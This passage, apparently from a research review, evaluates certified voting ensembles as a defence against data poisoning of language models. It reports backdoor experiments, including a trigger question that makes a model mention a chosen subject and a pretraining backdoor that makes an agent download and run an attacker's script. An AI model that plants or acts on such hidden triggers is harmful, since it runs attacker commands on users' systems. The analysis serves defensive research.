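| 1 | 100%, 8.1 tokens | 100%, 8.3 tokens | 100%, 8.0 tokens |
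| 3 | 99.6%, 6.6 tokens | 98.9%, 5.9 tokens | 99.2%, 7.7 tokens |
| 5 | 96.3%, 3.7 tokens | 90.6%, 3.2 tokens | 94.8%, 4.5 tokens |
| 7 | 85.5%, 1.9 tokens | 72.5%, 1.7 tokens | 80.1%, 2.7 tokens |
| 9 | 62.0%, 0.8 tokens | 42.4%, 0.8 tokens | 53.9%, 1.3 tokens |

The first token matters because many attacks work by making a model begin with "Sure" instead of "Sorry". But even against a single poisoned sample, the certificate covers only about eight tokens, or half a sentence. With 20 partitions, the budget cannot exceed ten samples, however large the dataset is. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, nine samples would be 0.009%, a far smaller share than in the tool-calling test.

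With an ordinary vote, first-token stability at a budget of nine was only 10% to 46%. The run-off helped much more here than in the image experiments of Rezaei and colleagues, where it added less than five percentage points, possibly because a language model has many tokens with similar meanings, and votes split among them in the first round combine in the second.

For validity, the target was the more helpful but potentially unsafe answer in each pair. On at least 95% of prompts, an attacker with a budget of five could not force the first token of that answer. With a budget of nine, that share fell to between 26% and 55%, but it rose to between 93% and 99% when the solver handled 100 prompts together. No single attack could therefore succeed on more than a few of the 100 prompts, though the guarantee does not identify which ones. The same calculation improved first-token stability by at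 most nine points, and the paper does not explain why validity gained so much more.

In the last test, Ghitu and Wicker ran a real backdoor attack, poisoning 10% of the preference data so that the question "What do you think?" would make the model mention a particular subject, such as Tesla or immigration. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time on a single model, but never more than 6% on the ensemble.

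At 10% poison, the attack almost certainly reaches every partition, so no certificate applies. Training time may also explain part of the difference. The single model trained for 5,000 steps and each ensemble member for only 250, which left the members much less time to learn the backdoor. A single model trained for 250 steps would have been a useful comparison.

### Poison in the pretrained model

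All 500 models in the tool-calling test contain the same frozen OLMo-2-1B weights. The partitions separate only the fine-tuning data, so the certificate assumes a trusted pretrained model. A backdoor in the shared weights could change all 500 votes at once. The vote would then be unanimous and have the maximum certified radius, even though the attacker had chosen the answer.

This is a large assumption, because most of a language model's training data comes from the public web. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor using 250 documents, which contained about 420,000 tokens, while their largest model trained on 260 billion. The number of documents needed stayed about the same when they trained their two smaller models on half or twice the usual amount of text. But the backdoor only produced gibberish, and they did not test whether it would survive later fine-tuning. Anthropic, which took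 part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent runs a command that downloads and executes the attacker's script. The trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, so a user could set it off by accident. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of prompts with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 52% with a 1.7-billion model and 93% with a 4-billion model. Choosing a larger base model could therefore make this assumption riskier.

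That attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which is far more than 250. With only 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the full rate. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but not to teach it every behaviour. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the outcome depended on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data.

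When an attacker only wants to make a model worse in general, the poisoned share of the training data does seem to matter. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the loss of quality on clean text grew roughly as a power of that share.

In practice, attackers can also get documents into pretraining data through public discussion areas on other people's web pages, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

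*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* found that DPO on clean data deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. But in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, it lowered the attack's success rate on the largest model only from 92.0% to 91.3%.

### Splitting the pretraining data

An operator could in principle remove the assumption by pretraining a separate model on each partition. A vote needs at least 500 partitions to certify anything against 250 inserted documents. The table applies this to the 260 billion tokens on which Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, and uses their rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

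| Partitions | Tokens per partition | Suitable model size | Most inserted documents covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 260 billion | 13 billion parameters | 0 |
| 20 | 13 billion | 650 million parameters | 10 |
| 500 | 520 million | 26 million parameters | 250 |

A model with 26 million parameters is less than a twentieth the size of the smallest one in the study, and voting would not supply the abilities that such small models lack. Training a full 13-billion-parameter model on every partition would take 130 trillion tokens and 500 times as much computing, and the operator would then have to run all 500 models to generate each token.

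Twenty partitions might still stop many real attacks. If 100 documents are still too few to plant the gibberish backdoor within a partition, an attacker would need more than 100 documents in at least ten partitions, or over 1,000 in total, instead of 250. This is only an estimate, based on one kind of attack. The ensemble would also probably be closer in ability to a 650-million-parameter model than to the 13-billion-parameter model it replaced.

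### Fine-tuning again and again

If the operator trusts the base model, the hash-based updates described earlier also work for adapters, as long as the operator retrains each affected adapter from the base model, using only that adapter's partition.

Many companies fine-tune in stages, for example first on written answers and then on preferences. Each copy of the model must then go through every stage using only the data in its own partition, and the poisoning budget covers all stages combined. If all the copies started preference training from one shared fine-tuned model, the operator would also have to trust the data used to train that model. The same problem arises when the developer releases a new base model that has learned from users' conversations.

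Running hundreds of adapters takes a lot of compute, so an operator will be tempted to merge them into one model. The proof doesn't hold for the merged model, because it relies on each poisoned adapter having only one vote. Merging averages the adapters' weights instead, and a large enough change to one adapter can dominate the average, as in federated learning. The operator could limit the size of the changes, but a certificate would also have to bound how a change in the weights affects the output, as the interval methods do for small networks.

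Distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of others, looks more promising. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a separate teacher model on data from each source. It generates answers by giving each possible next token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it, then rescaling the results, so a token to which only one teacher gives a high probability becomes unlikely. It then trains a new student model on these answers.

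In one test, two teachers had learned to end their answers with a joke, and each had also learned a different unwanted opening word. The student ended 301 of 320 answers with the joke and never used either opening word. Averaging the teachers' adapters instead preserved more of the unwanted behaviour. Answering with the student also requires running only one model.

Narang and colleagues offer no certificate, and they did not test poison adapted to the rule. The result also depends on how many sources are bad. In another test, where a token needed support from three of four teachers, the number of answers with bad medical advice, out of 80, rose from 1 with one bad teacher to 13 with two and 36 with three.

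The voting proof would carry over to a student in one case. The operator fixes a trusted list of prompts in advance, has the ensemble answer them by vote, and trains the student on the answers with a fixed random seed. If every answer is stable at a budget of $r$, no attack within that budget can change the student's training data, so none can change the student. Everything the student writes would then have a radius of at least $r$, and producing it would require running only one model.

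This is an inference from the proof, and neither paper tests it. The argument fails if even one answer is unstable. Leaving out the unstable answers does not fix this, for the same reason as with feedback on uncertified answers. The preference-trained models above are far from meeting the condition, since on average only about the first eight tokens of their answers were stable against one poisoned sample.
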